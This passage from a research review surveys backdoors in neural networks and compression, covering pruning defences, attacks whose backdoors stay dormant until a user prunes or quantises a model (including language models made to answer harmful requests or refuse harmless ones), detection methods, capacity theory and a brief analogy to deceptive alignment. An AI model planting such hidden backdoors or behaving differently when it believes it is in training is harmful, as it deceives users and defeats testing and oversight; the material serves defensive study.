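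Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by trying to reconstruct the trigger from the network. For each class, they searched for the smallest patch that would make the network predict that class. For the coloured trigger, the patch recovered from the winning ticket had a size of 29.8, close to the 25 pixels of the real trigger, and it produced the target class 99.6% of the time. This suggests that the ticket had not simply collapsed into always predicting the target class, since such a network would need practically no patch. The patch recovered from the unpruned network was larger, at 78.7, and worked only 48.0% of the time.

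The reconstruction started from images of random noise, so it needed no clean data. It also worked on the YouTube face dataset, which has 1,283 classes. There, searching the unpruned network identified the wrong target class, while searching the winning ticket identified the right one and produced a patch that worked 67% of the time. Extreme pruning may be more useful for exposing a backdoor than for removing it.

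To find the winning ticket without knowing the trigger, Chen and colleagues compare each pruned network A with a copy B that they have trained for ten more steps on the poisoned data. They then mix the weights of the two networks in varying proportions. If E is the training error, the Trojan score is

score = max E(αA + (1 − α)B) − [E(A) + E(B)] / 2, for α between 0 and 1

The score measures the error barrier between the two networks, which is the highest error on the straight line between them minus the average of their own errors. If A has an error of 90%, B has an error of 70% and the highest error on the line is 92%, the score is 12 percentage points. Without a backdoor, A and B should behave alike and the score should be close to zero. Because the line includes both endpoints, the score is always at least half the difference between their errors, so part of it reflects only how much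 ten steps of training changed the network.

The winning ticket was the one with the highest score, but the method identified a false peak in two of ten runs on unpoisoned data and missed the winning ticket in three of ten runs with a clean-label attack.

The ten extra training steps also lowered the winning ticket's attack success rate, even though the data still contained the trigger. Chen and colleagues infer that the backdoor resides mostly in the pattern of surviving connections. Their inference is hard to follow, because the extra training changes the values of the weights but not the pattern, so the drop in attack success seems to show that the values matter. The drop also shows that a backdoor can survive the deletion of nearly every weight and still be sensitive to small changes in the few that remain.

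### Why pruning by magnitude may spare the trigger

Pruning by magnitude might preserve a backdoor because it deletes the smallest weights first. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues ranked neurons by how much adding the trigger to an image changed their activity. The neurons that changed most tended to have larger weights, so this kind of pruning would tend to leave them in place.

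Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deleted filters one at a time and recorded how much the loss rose on clean images and on triggered ones. Most filters that served the backdoor had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the clean task. They attribute this to weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss. Under weight decay, a filter's size reflects everything it does, so a backdoor filter is larger than its contribution to the clean task alone would explain. However, they found that two more advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, may produce backdoor filters with small weights, which pruning by magnitude might remove.

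If large neurons carry the backdoor, deleting those neurons should weaken it. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested this by pruning neurons with a large ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value among a set of numbers. The attack success rate fell from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.7%. Stricter pruning lowered accuracy further and still left the attack success rate at 42.99%.

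The two-weight classifier described earlier shows the same effect, since the trigger had the larger weight and pruning by magnitude removed the task's weight instead. The comparison with *Quarantine* is only suggestive, because the studies of neuron size looked at whole neurons or filters, while *Quarantine* removed individual weights, and a large filter can contain many small weights.

### Why fine-pruning gave the opposite result

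Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier pruning defence for also retraining on clean data, which makes it impossible to tell which step removed the backdoor. The objection is reasonable, but it does not explain the results of Liu and colleagues, whose face-recognition backdoor stopped working after pruning alone.

Several other differences could explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues removed the least active channels from one late layer, where the trigger may depend on a few channels. Chen and colleagues removed the smallest weights throughout the network, so the trigger's signal may have had other routes to the output. The attacks and architectures also differed.

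The most important difference may be that *Quarantine* retrained the surviving weights after each deletion on data that still contained the trigger, so each round could teach the network the backdoor again. Each round also restarted from weights that had already had three passes through the data. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, most triggers took only two passes to learn, though with ten times as much poison. *Quarantine* therefore shows that a sparse network can learn and keep a backdoor when its training data contain the trigger, but not whether a defender could prune the backdoor out of a finished network.

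Chen and colleagues also varied the pruning method. Winning tickets still appeared when they pruned by magnitude in a single step, and when they used SNIP, which ranks connections by their estimated effect on the loss, so repeated rounds are unnecessary. Random pruning produced no winning ticket, so the choice of weights matters. Iterative pruning also failed when they removed 40% of the weights per round instead of 20%. They suggest that this was too aggressive, but pruning in a single step is more aggressive still, and it worked. None of these variants used clean training data or activity on clean inputs.

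The experiments that come closest to separating the explanations combine the pruning rule and the later training in different ways:

| Experiment | What it prunes | Training during or after pruning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, pruning only | Least active channels | None | 99% → 0%, 77% → 13%, 98% → 35% |
| *Temporal Poisoning* | Least active neurons | None | Unchanged in three cases, down by at most 28 points in others |
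| Zhu and colleagues, fine-pruning | Least active neurons | Clean data | 96% → 22% on average |
| Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning only | Nothing | Clean data | 96% → 39% on average |
| Chen and colleagues, below 90% sparsity | Smallest weights | Poisoned data | Close to its original value |

Liu and colleagues and *Temporal Poisoning* both pruned by activity without retraining the network, but their results conflict. The attack and the kind of network can evidently change the outcome.

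Zhu and colleagues compared fine-tuning alone with fine-pruning, which adds pruning, against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same network and 5% of the clean training data. Adding pruning lowered the attack success rate in six cases and raised it in four, two of them only slightly. Against an attack that blends a faint image into the whole picture, the success rate was 82% after fine-tuning and 8% after fine-pruning. Against a clean-label attack, it was 11% after fine-tuning and 79% after fine-pruning. Pruning by activity therefore often helps remove a backdoor, but it can also make retraining less effective at removing one. The idle-neuron account does not explain this second effect.

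The same defence against the same kind of attack can give opposite results. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-pruning reduced the success rate of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.84%. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports 99.98% for the same attack after fine-pruning, and an average of 75% across ten attacks on that dataset. Zhu and colleagues used a PreAct-ResNet18, while *Anti-Backdoor Learning* used a WideResNet-16-1, and their settings for the defence may also have differed. Comparing results from different papers is therefore not enough to attribute the disagreement between *Quarantine* and fine-pruning to the pruning rule.

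*ToxScreen* avoids part of this problem by applying magnitude, random and structured pruning to the same backdoored language models. It does not prune by activity or vary the retraining data, so it cannot settle the disagreement either. A decisive experiment would prune some copies of one backdoored network by magnitude and others by activity, until they had lost the same amount of clean accuracy. Copies from each group would then be compared after no retraining, retraining on clean data and retraining on poisoned data. If the backdoor sits in idle neurons, pruning by activity should remove it before any retraining. If it is a strong feature that the network uses widely, it should survive both kinds of pruning, and only retraining on clean data should weaken it.

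## The view that compression gives attackers an opening

The two accounts so far mostly concern backdoors designed without compression in mind. A third view starts from a supplier who controls training and expects the user to compress the model. Compression follows published rules, so the supplier can predict roughly what it will do and release a model that behaves well at full size but misbehaves once compressed. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack also anticipated compression, but it preserved a working backdoor through pruning, whereas here the backdoor does not work until the user compresses the model.

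### Many models, one compressed model

Compression discards information, so many different networks compress to the same one. Quantisation to 8 bits, for example, turns a weight w into an integer

Q(w) = round(w / s) + z

where s is the step size and z is an offset. If s is 0.1 and z is 0, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 3, and the compressed network treats both as 0.3. Pruning discards even more, since every deleted weight becomes zero whatever its value was.

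Compression changes each weight only slightly, but the changes can add up. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and its weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1. In an ordinary network, the rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.9. If every error were 0.04 in the same direction, the total would be 40. Two networks with the same compressed version can therefore respond very differently to some inputs, and inspecting the full-size network may reveal little about the compressed one.

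Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, state the attacker's aim as four conditions. Let f be the full-size network and f̂ the compressed one. For a clean input x with correct label y, the same input with the trigger x_tr, and the attacker's chosen label t, the attacker wants

f(x) = y, f̂(x) = y, f(x_tr) = y, f̂(x_tr) = t

An ordinary backdoor does not meet the third condition, because the released network already responds to the trigger. When all four conditions hold, even a tester who knew the trigger would find nothing wrong with the released network. Tian and colleagues compare this to a long-known type of software flaw, in which an attacker exploits the gap between when a system checks something and when it uses it.

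### Image classifiers

In the attack scenario, a public repository tests a model for backdoors and publishes it. A developer downloads the model, compresses it to run on a small device and checks its accuracy, but relies on the repository's backdoor test.

Tian and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs, with a white square as the trigger. Before compression, the networks classified at least 91% of triggered images correctly. After 8-bit quantisation, the average attack success rate was between 74% and 99.9%, depending on the network and dataset. After 30% pruning, it was between 89% and 99%. Quantisation reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage points and pruning by at most about 4, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably have accepted the compressed network.

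The quantisation attack was less reliable than the averages suggest. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its success rate averaged 80% over five target classes, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. An attack that worked almost perfectly for four of the classes and almost never for the fifth would produce these figures.

The attacker needs control of training and a fair idea of how the user will compress the network. Tian and colleagues assumed that the user would quantise it with PyTorch's standard 8-bit tool. The attacker did not know which calibration images the tool would use to choose step sizes for the neurons' outputs. When the user calibrated with pictures of house numbers instead of training images, the attack's success rate on traffic signs fell from 88% to 57% for VGG-16, but only from 99.9% to 98.9% for ResNet-18.

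In the pruning attacks, the attacker knew the pruning tool and the user did not retrain the network. A backdoor prepared for a pruning rate of exactly 30% often weakened quickly at other rates. A backdoor prepared for the whole range from 30% to 50% succeeded more than 89% of the time across that range, except in one case where it succeeded 65% of the time.

Attackers don't face even this uncertainty when a network is pruned for certain hardware. Recent NVIDIA chips run a network up to twice as fast if two of every four consecutive weights are zero, a pattern known as 2:4 sparsity. Pruning to this pattern always removes 50% of the weights, and standard tools keep the two largest in each group. *Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of an attack designed for this pattern, tested on ten architectures with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.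 The average attack success rate was about 4% in the released networks and 99.9% after pruning, while clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

They also tested Tian and colleagues' attack under the same pattern. It succeeded 99.4% of the time with the basic rule, but many tools first rearrange the columns of weights so that they delete fewer large ones. With rearrangement, its average success rate fell to 67.9%, and to 30% for one network. The stronger version of the new attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time, because its designers could prove that rearranging would not change which weights the tool deleted. A supplier therefore knows exactly which network the user will end up with and can test the backdoor before releasing the model.

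### Language models

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of attack to the pruning of language models. Once the user prunes the model, it misbehaves on ordinary prompts that contain no trigger. They tested the attack on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and for three kinds of misbehaviour: answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and inserting the word "McDonald's" into answers.

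The attacker controls the model before release and knows the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running language models. These are magnitude pruning; Wanda, which ranks weights by their size times the typical strength of their input; and SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it deletes. The attacker does not know which method the user will choose, how many weights it will remove or what calibration text it will use.

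The table gives the range of attack success rates across Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The percentages in the headings are the share of weights removed.

| Misbehaviour | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 2–9% | 92–96% | 36–89% | 81–93% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 1–2% | 93–96% | 68–99% | 97–98% |
| Inserts the chosen word | 0–1% | 62–94% | 34–62% | 97–99.5% |

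Before pruning, the attacked models' scores on general benchmarks changed by less than three points on average. The attacked Llama model also refused harmful requests more often than the original, so a user comparing the two might have preferred the attacked one.

Part of the increase in harmful answers comes from pruning itself. The original Qwen model answered 7.7% of the harmful requests before pruning and 22.0% after Wanda removed half of its weights. This matters most where the attack was weak. With SparseGPT and 2:4 sparsity, the attack added almost nothing to Llama's harmful answers, since the attacked model answered 19.3% of harmful requests and the original, pruned the same way, answered 18.7%.

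Egashira and several of the same colleagues had already shown that quantisation can activate hidden misbehaviour in language models, first in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) and then, for the widely used GGUF format, in *Mind the Gap* (2025). As in the pruning attack, the attacker had to control the whole model before its release.

In a more recent attack, the attacker needs to control much less. Users often customise a language model with an adapter, a small file of additional weights that someone else may have trained. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, consider a user who takes the base model from a trusted source and only the adapter from the attacker. The user tests W + ΔW, where W is the base model's weights and ΔW is the adapter's, but deploys Q(W) + ΔW, where Q(W) is the quantised base. The difference, Q(W) − W, is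 the base model's ordinary rounding error. The adapter responds to this error, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the base model or the quantisation tool.

This attack has no visible trigger either, but it affects only one kind of input, such as requests about a controlled substance. The first adapter made Llama-3.1-8B a content filter, and the attack made it label unsafe requests as safe. With the second, Mistral-7B reported negative financial news as neutral, and with the third, Qwen3-4B called the wrong software function. At full precision, the attack succeeded on 7.3% of the targeted inputs for the filter, 1.3% for the financial model and 0% for function calls. The filter without the attack also labelled unsafe requests as safe 7.3% of the time. Under five methods of 4-bit quantisation, the attack's success rate was 48–94% for the filter, 94–100% for the financial model and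 88–98% for function calls.

The attacker had prepared the adapters for one setting of each method. Using other settings barely changed the attack's success rate with one method, but reduced it to as little as 25% with others. At 8 bits the rate was only 12% to 16%, perhaps because finer rounding changes the base model less. Merging the adapter into the base model before quantising also weakened the attack in some cases, but one merged model still made the wrong function call 98% of the time.

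### Distillation and the compression tool

Distillation is harder to exploit in this way because it normally trains new weights on data that the user chooses. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the closest case, in which the teacher is clean but an attacker has manipulated some of the images used to train the student. The student learns a backdoor from the teacher's outputs on those images. The attack remained effective with 10% of the images manipulated. As with quantisation, a user who has checked only the teacher is exposed, but the attacker has to control the distillation data rather than the released model.

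*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes a different attack on language models, in which the teacher already has a working backdoor and the attacker chooses a trigger likely to pass to the student. A thorough test of the teacher could in principle find that backdoor.

A compression tool can also introduce a backdoor itself. Quantisation usually rounds each weight to the nearest available value, but a tool could round it up or down instead. With n weights, that gives up to 2ⁿ different compressed networks from the same original. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) shows that an attacker who controls these choices can put a backdoor into a network while compressing it, even if the supplier of the original model is honest.

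### Consequences for the removal claim

These attacks make compression unsafe as a default precaution, because a user who prunes or quantises an unfamiliar model may activate a dormant backdoor. Unchanged accuracy on clean inputs is not evidence that the compressed model is safe, since the attacker has prepared it to perform well on those inputs.

The high success rates in these studies came from backdoors designed for the compression that the researchers then applied, so they do not show that ordinary backdoors survive compression. Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested an ordinary backdoor for comparison. It survived 4-bit quantisation, but they had placed it in an adapter that was not itself quantised.

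Most of the attacks also require control over the finished weights. An attacker who can only poison a public dataset cannot tune the full-size network to hide the backdoor. Someone who trains a model on doubtful data is therefore less exposed to these attacks than someone who downloads a finished model, unless they distil their own model on data that an attacker has manipulated.

These experiments also mostly used standard engineering methods of compression, whereas fine-pruning relies on the defender's own clean data. A supplier might be able to prepare for fine-pruning as well, but success against magnitude pruning or 8-bit rounding does not show this.

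### Testing the compressed model

As a defence, Tian and colleagues propose testing the model in the form in which it will run. They tried this on their CIFAR-10 networks with two detectors. Meta Neural Trojan Detection is a classifier trained to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger as a small patch, much as Chen and colleagues did. Tian and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

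For the three networks with quantisation-activated backdoors, the first detector's AUC rose from 0.49, 0.77 and 0.87 at full size to 0.89, 0.99 and 1.00 after quantisation. Pruned networks were usually easy to detect too, but not VGG-16 with the backdoor prepared for a range of pruning rates, where the first detector scored 0.68 and Neural Cleanse scored 0.18, much worse than guessing. Each of the first detector's full-size scores came from only five backdoored and ten clean networks, so small differences mean little.

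Quantised networks also create a technical problem for detectors. Neural Cleanse finds its patch by following gradients, which show how a small change to the image would change the output. Rounding makes almost all of these gradients zero, so Tian and colleagues ran only the other detector on quantised networks. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) points out that no one had systematically studied how existing defences perform after quantisation. If these defences fail on quantised networks, testing the deployed model protects less than it seems to.

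Li, Zhu and colleagues propose a test that needs no gradients. The user runs the same labelled examples through the full-precision and quantised versions and counts the answers that were acceptable before quantisation but not after. The user rejects the adapter if any group of examples has too many such answers. The test caught the attacked adapters every time in 14 of 15 combinations of task and quantisation method, and 99% of the time in the other. It rejected clean adapters in only two combinations, 4% and 1% of the time.

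The comparison worked so well partly because the test examples included the kind of input the attack affected. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase or a white square would leave the answers to ordinary examples unchanged, so the comparison would not reveal it.

### Changing the compression or repairing the result

Users can also make their compression harder to predict by choosing an unusual method or varying its settings. Rearranging the weights, changing the calibration images and using 8 bits instead of 4 all weakened some of the attacks. But Tian and colleagues' weakened attack still succeeded about two thirds of the time on average, and *Silent Until Sparse* showed that a later attacker could allow for the variation that had weakened that attack. Adding a second kind of compression did not reliably help. When Egashira and colleagues quantised their pruned Qwen model, the attack success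 rate was between 85% and 128% of its previous value.

Changing the calibration data can reduce harmful answers, depending on the pruning method. Egashira and colleagues calibrated the pruning methods on harmful requests followed by refusals instead of general text. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, this reduced harmful answers from between 36% and 89% to less than 4%, but lowered general benchmark scores by about 3.6 points. It made little difference with Wanda, which does not adjust the remaining weights.

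Whether retraining removes the behaviour seems to depend on the examples the user has. In *Silent Until Sparse*, retraining the pruned networks on clean images equal to 10% of the training set left the attack success rate at 99.7% or higher. Egashira and colleagues found that retraining on general text did not help either, but mixing in refusals of harmful requests brought harmful answers close to zero after five training steps. Li, Zhu and colleagues retrained the adapter together with the quantised base on up to 256 trusted examples, which reduced the average attack success rate to below 6% in all three tasks. The successful repairs used examples of the task that the attacker had corrupted. Clean images contain no trigger, so retraining on them does not directly correct the network's response to it.

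Pruning was a poor defence for the adapters. Deleting the smallest 30% of their weights left average attack success rates of 68%, 99% and 93%, which agrees with the earlier evidence that pruning by magnitude can leave a backdoor intact.

Other defences try to find the affected neurons. According to *Silent Until Sparse*, two defences that Li and others published in 2024 rely on backdoor neurons having larger rounding errors and outputs that change more under quantisation. This approach applies only to quantisation, since pruning does not round weights. It may also be less useful against a malicious adapter, because the base model is genuine and its rounding errors should look normal.

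In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) aim to remove both ordinary and compression-activated backdoors from image classifiers. They retrain the network on a few clean images to widen the gap between its score for the backdoor's class and its scores for the others, then prune the channels associated with the backdoor. They report that this works on convolutional networks and vision transformers with as little as 0.1% of the clean data, or 50 training images for CIFAR-10. The method compares scores across a fixed set of classes, so it isn't obvious how to apply it to a language model that misbehaves in free text.

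## Whether a backdoor needs spare capacity

The three views differ on where a backdoor sits and what compression does to it, but none of them establishes that a backdoor needs spare capacity. If it doesn't, shrinking a model will not by itself remove a backdoor, and compression will work only when it happens to delete the right weights. Manoj and Blum prove a version of the capacity claim in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* for an attacker who can only add examples to the training data. They define spare capacity as what a class of models can learn on top of its task.

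### Patches and the attacker's goal

The theory covers classification with two labels, +1 and −1. A function h* gives every input its true label, and clean inputs come from a distribution D. The learner has a class H of possible classifiers, such as all linear ones, and chooses the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data (empirical risk minimisation).

A trigger is a patch function, which turns an input x into another input, patch(x), without changing its true label. For example, a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The attacker must choose the patch from a given set, such as the patches that each add a fixed vector to the input.

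The attacker picks a target label t, patches m random examples of the other class, labels them t and adds them to the training set. For the attack to succeed, some classifier in H must fit all the clean and poisoned training examples without error. The learned classifier must also, with high probability, assign t to nearly all patched inputs from the other class, however many clean examples the learner has. Given enough clean examples, this classifier will be accurate on clean inputs too.

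### The definition and the two theorems

Take k non-empty sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, that do not overlap. The class H can memorise them on top of h* if, for every choice of labels b₁ to bₖ, it contains a classifier ĥ such that

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and P[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for clean x

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. With three sets there are eight ways to choose the labels, and for each one H must contain a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs. The sets are irrelevant to the task, since their labels have no effect on clean accuracy.

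An older measure, the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, with no condition on clean data. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d. Memorization capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, because if one takes one point from each memorised set, the class can label those points in every way. One can think of the gap as the flexibility that the task uses up. If every clean input is the same point, the task uses up almost nothing, and the two measures can be equal for linear classifiers through the origin.

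To apply this to backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only the sets that allowed patches can produce, each consisting of the patched versions of all clean inputs outside the target class. They prove that if the capacity counted this way is at least 1, a successful attack exists, and if it is 0, none does. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label. The number of poisoned examples that suffices for one backdoor is of the order of

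m ≈ (VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. A fixed number of poisoned examples is therefore enough even when they are a vanishing fraction of the training set.

The proof that capacity suffices starts from the fact that if H can memorise the patched inputs, it contains a classifier that fits both the clean and poisoned training examples perfectly. A standard result of learning theory then implies that any classifier that fits enough examples of both kinds perfectly will also do well on new examples of both kinds.

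Conversely, suppose an attack succeeds. If patched inputs had positive probability among clean inputs, the backdoored classifier would misclassify them, and its clean error could not fall below a certain level. So patched inputs must have probability zero. The backdoored classifier gives them the label t and h* gives them the other label, so H can give them either label without affecting clean accuracy. Its capacity is therefore at least 1.

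This argument requires that the attacker can make the loss of clean accuracy as small as they like. Suppose one ordinary photograph in a thousand happens to contain the trigger. A network that obeys the trigger is wrong on up to 0.1% of clean images, so the attack fails by this definition, but few users would notice the difference. Zero capacity rules out a backdoor with no loss of clean accuracy, but a practical attacker may accept a small loss.

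### Three cases

Manoj and Blum first calculate the capacity for linear classifiers in d dimensions whose clean inputs all lie in a subspace of s dimensions. The capacity is at least d − s, because each direction the data don't use can carry a trigger. If images have 1,000 pixels but clean images vary in only 50 directions, an attacker has room for at least 950 backdoors. When d is large enough compared with s, the attacker doesn't need to know the data, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the subspace and so makes a good trigger.

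In the two-weight classifier described earlier, d is 2 and s is 1, because x2 is always 0 on clean inputs. The capacity is therefore at least 1, and it is in fact exactly 1. Clean data determine only that the weight on x1 must be positive. With a weight of 3 on x2, the network classifies every triggered input as positive, and with a weight of −3 it classifies every triggered input as negative. Neither weight affects clean inputs. After the coordinates are rotated, both are equally active on clean inputs, so the network has no idle neuron, but its capacity is still 1.

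For linear classifiers through the origin, the capacity is zero when the clean inputs fill a convex body (a solid region without dents or holes), so that every small ball inside it has some probability of containing a clean input. The clean inputs then determine the classifier completely, because tilting its boundary by any amount would misclassify a region that clean inputs reach. This holds in any number of dimensions, so a linear classifier with a million weights may have no room for a backdoor.

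A backdoor can exist even when clean data fill the whole input space, as a third case shows. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes sign at most s times along that interval, and the learner's classifiers may change sign up to d times. Giving a single point the wrong label adds at most two sign changes, one on each side, and a single point has probability zero, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With s = 1 and d = 5, an attacker can plant two backdoors. Such a trigger is rather artificial, since it must move every input to exactly the same point.

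### What the theorem leaves open

The same class of linear classifiers has a capacity of at least d − s on some data and 0 on other data, so the number of parameters does not determine capacity. A user cannot tell from a model's size whether it has room for a backdoor, and shrinking the model does not necessarily remove that room.

The capacity also depends on which triggers the attacker may use. How the learner chooses a classifier does not change the capacity, but it can determine whether an attack goes unnoticed. In one of Manoj and Blum's results, the trigger shifts an input by no more than γ, the margin between the clean inputs and the best boundary. The learner requires a score of at least 1 on positive examples and at most −1 on negative ones, and limits the length of the weight vector to 1/γ without reducing the number of weights. For the trigger to work, the score would have to rise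 from −1 to 1 over a distance of at most γ, which requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ. With enough poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot fit the training set, and this failure makes the attack detectable.

They also propose a defence for when the learner knows which patches are possible. The learner trains the classifier to be correct on the worst patched version of each example. If the training error stays high, the data probably contain a backdoor, and if it becomes low, the classifier resists every possible patch. In their experiments on MNIST, the training error rose with the share of poisoned images.

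The theorems assume two classes of roughly comparable size, a classifier in H with no errors, a learner that minimises training error and an attacker who only poisons data, so they do not cover a supplier who sets weights by hand. Manoj and Blum also note that arguments based on VC dimension do not explain why neural networks generalise. The networks studied by Zhang and colleagues could fit random labels, and for such networks the formula for m may give a number far larger than any attacker needs.

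### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, drop the assumption of data poisoning. Their attacker may replace a function with any other function from the same class. The defender does not have to repair the model or decide whether it has a backdoor, but only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives as an input. They describe this as a game:

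1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half of the time, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random and chosen after f. Otherwise the attacker could choose two functions that are equally plausible as the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one has the backdoor.

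If the defender has unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that they can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in a thousand. When it affects more than that, the attacker can leave the defender guessing. A class with VC dimension d can label some set of d points in every possible way, so if the inputs come evenly from that set, the attacker can change the answer on one point and the new function will look as natural as the old one.

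The defender wins by relearning the function from a small sample. They label roughly 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function they received, learn a new function from them and use it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A sample this small will probably miss every input on which f and f* differ, so the new function predicts what f would have answered. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the function they received. Christiano and colleagues call this a kind of regularisation, because it replaces a strange function with a more normal one that is close to it.

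In both theories, less flexible classes are easier to defend, but for different reasons. For Manoj and Blum, a class with no spare capacity cannot contain a backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean data intact. In the game, the class may contain many backdoored functions, but a low VC dimension makes them easier to detect. The trigger in the game is also an ordinary input, whereas Manoj and Blum's patched inputs never occur in the clean data. Because the attacker in the game chooses the distribution of inputs, the condition on VC dimension applies to the whole class rather than to one dataset.

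The exact strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for every class that a fast algorithm can learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no fast defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that nobody can find the change in reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they find it more plausible that a trained network would be hard to read in a looser sense.

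For some classes, the defender can avoid relearning. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, an attacker who wants to change the answer on very few of them has to use a leaf at the end of a long path, so the defender can flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf. This resembles the search for neurons that are idle on clean inputs.

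An example that Christiano and colleagues credit to Thomas Read shows that the same idea fails for logical formulas. The original formula, "xₙ and xₙ₋₁", needs one gate. The backdoored formula gives a different answer on just one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, but it is a long chain of gates. On random inputs, every gate receives each combination of input values at least an eighth of the time, so no gate is idle. A backdoor can therefore take up extra room without leaving any part that a defender could pick out by its activity.

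Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when subtle cues suggest it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the decision-tree defence does.

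### Restricting what fine-tuning can learn

Researchers can test whether a backdoor needs spare capacity by restricting a model's capacity during training and checking whether it still learns the backdoor. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model, on poisoned datasets for sentiment, news topics and hate speech. The trigger was either a meaningless word or a particular sentence structure. The model first learned mainly the features of the task, and learned the trigger properly only later.

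They restricted capacity by leaving the original model unchanged and training only small added components. Ordinary versions of this approach, including adapters, did not protect well against the backdoor. They then generated all the added weights from a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck. With adapters on the sentiment task, shortening the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 reduced the success rate of the meaningless-word trigger from 97.15% to 8.11% and lowered clean accuracy only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

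This may be weaker support for the capacity claim than it seems, because the step that turns the bottleneck into adapter weights is also trainable. That step multiplies the bottleneck by a large matrix, and if the matrix can take any values, even a single non-zero number can produce any set of adapter weights. The short bottleneck would then affect only how quickly or in what order training reaches different models, not which models it can reach.

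Their other experiments also suggest that the length and speed of training matter. With all the model's weights trainable, lowering the learning rate or cutting the number of passes through the data from ten to two or one usually reduced the attack success rate greatly and hardly affected clean accuracy. These models had as much capacity as before, and the backdoor was weak because training stopped or slowed before the model had learned it. The sentence-structure trigger on news topics, however, remained effective despite shorter or slower training, perhaps because it changed the texts so much that the model learned it easily.

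*Anti-Backdoor Learning* found the opposite order in image classifiers, which learned most triggers before the task. This is probably because those classifiers started from scratch, whereas RoBERTa already had features useful for judging sentiment and needed little training to apply them. If so, restricting training favours the task or the trigger, whichever is easier to learn. It protects a pre-trained model whose task is easy, but may preserve the backdoor in a network where the trigger is easier to learn, as in Chen and colleagues' smallest subnetworks, which had learned the trigger but not the task.

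### Larger models

If backdoors need spare capacity, larger models might be easier to poison. Evidence from language models tends to support this, but not consistently. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports an attack with 100 poisoned examples on models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified triggered texts more than twice as often as the smallest one, and accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. In the two larger models, the attack took effect mostly after three to six passes through the data. The paper therefore suggests stopping training early as a possible defence, much as Zhu, Qin and colleagues do. In a second experiment, the attack aimed to make the models worse at their tasks in general, and the largest model was the least affected.

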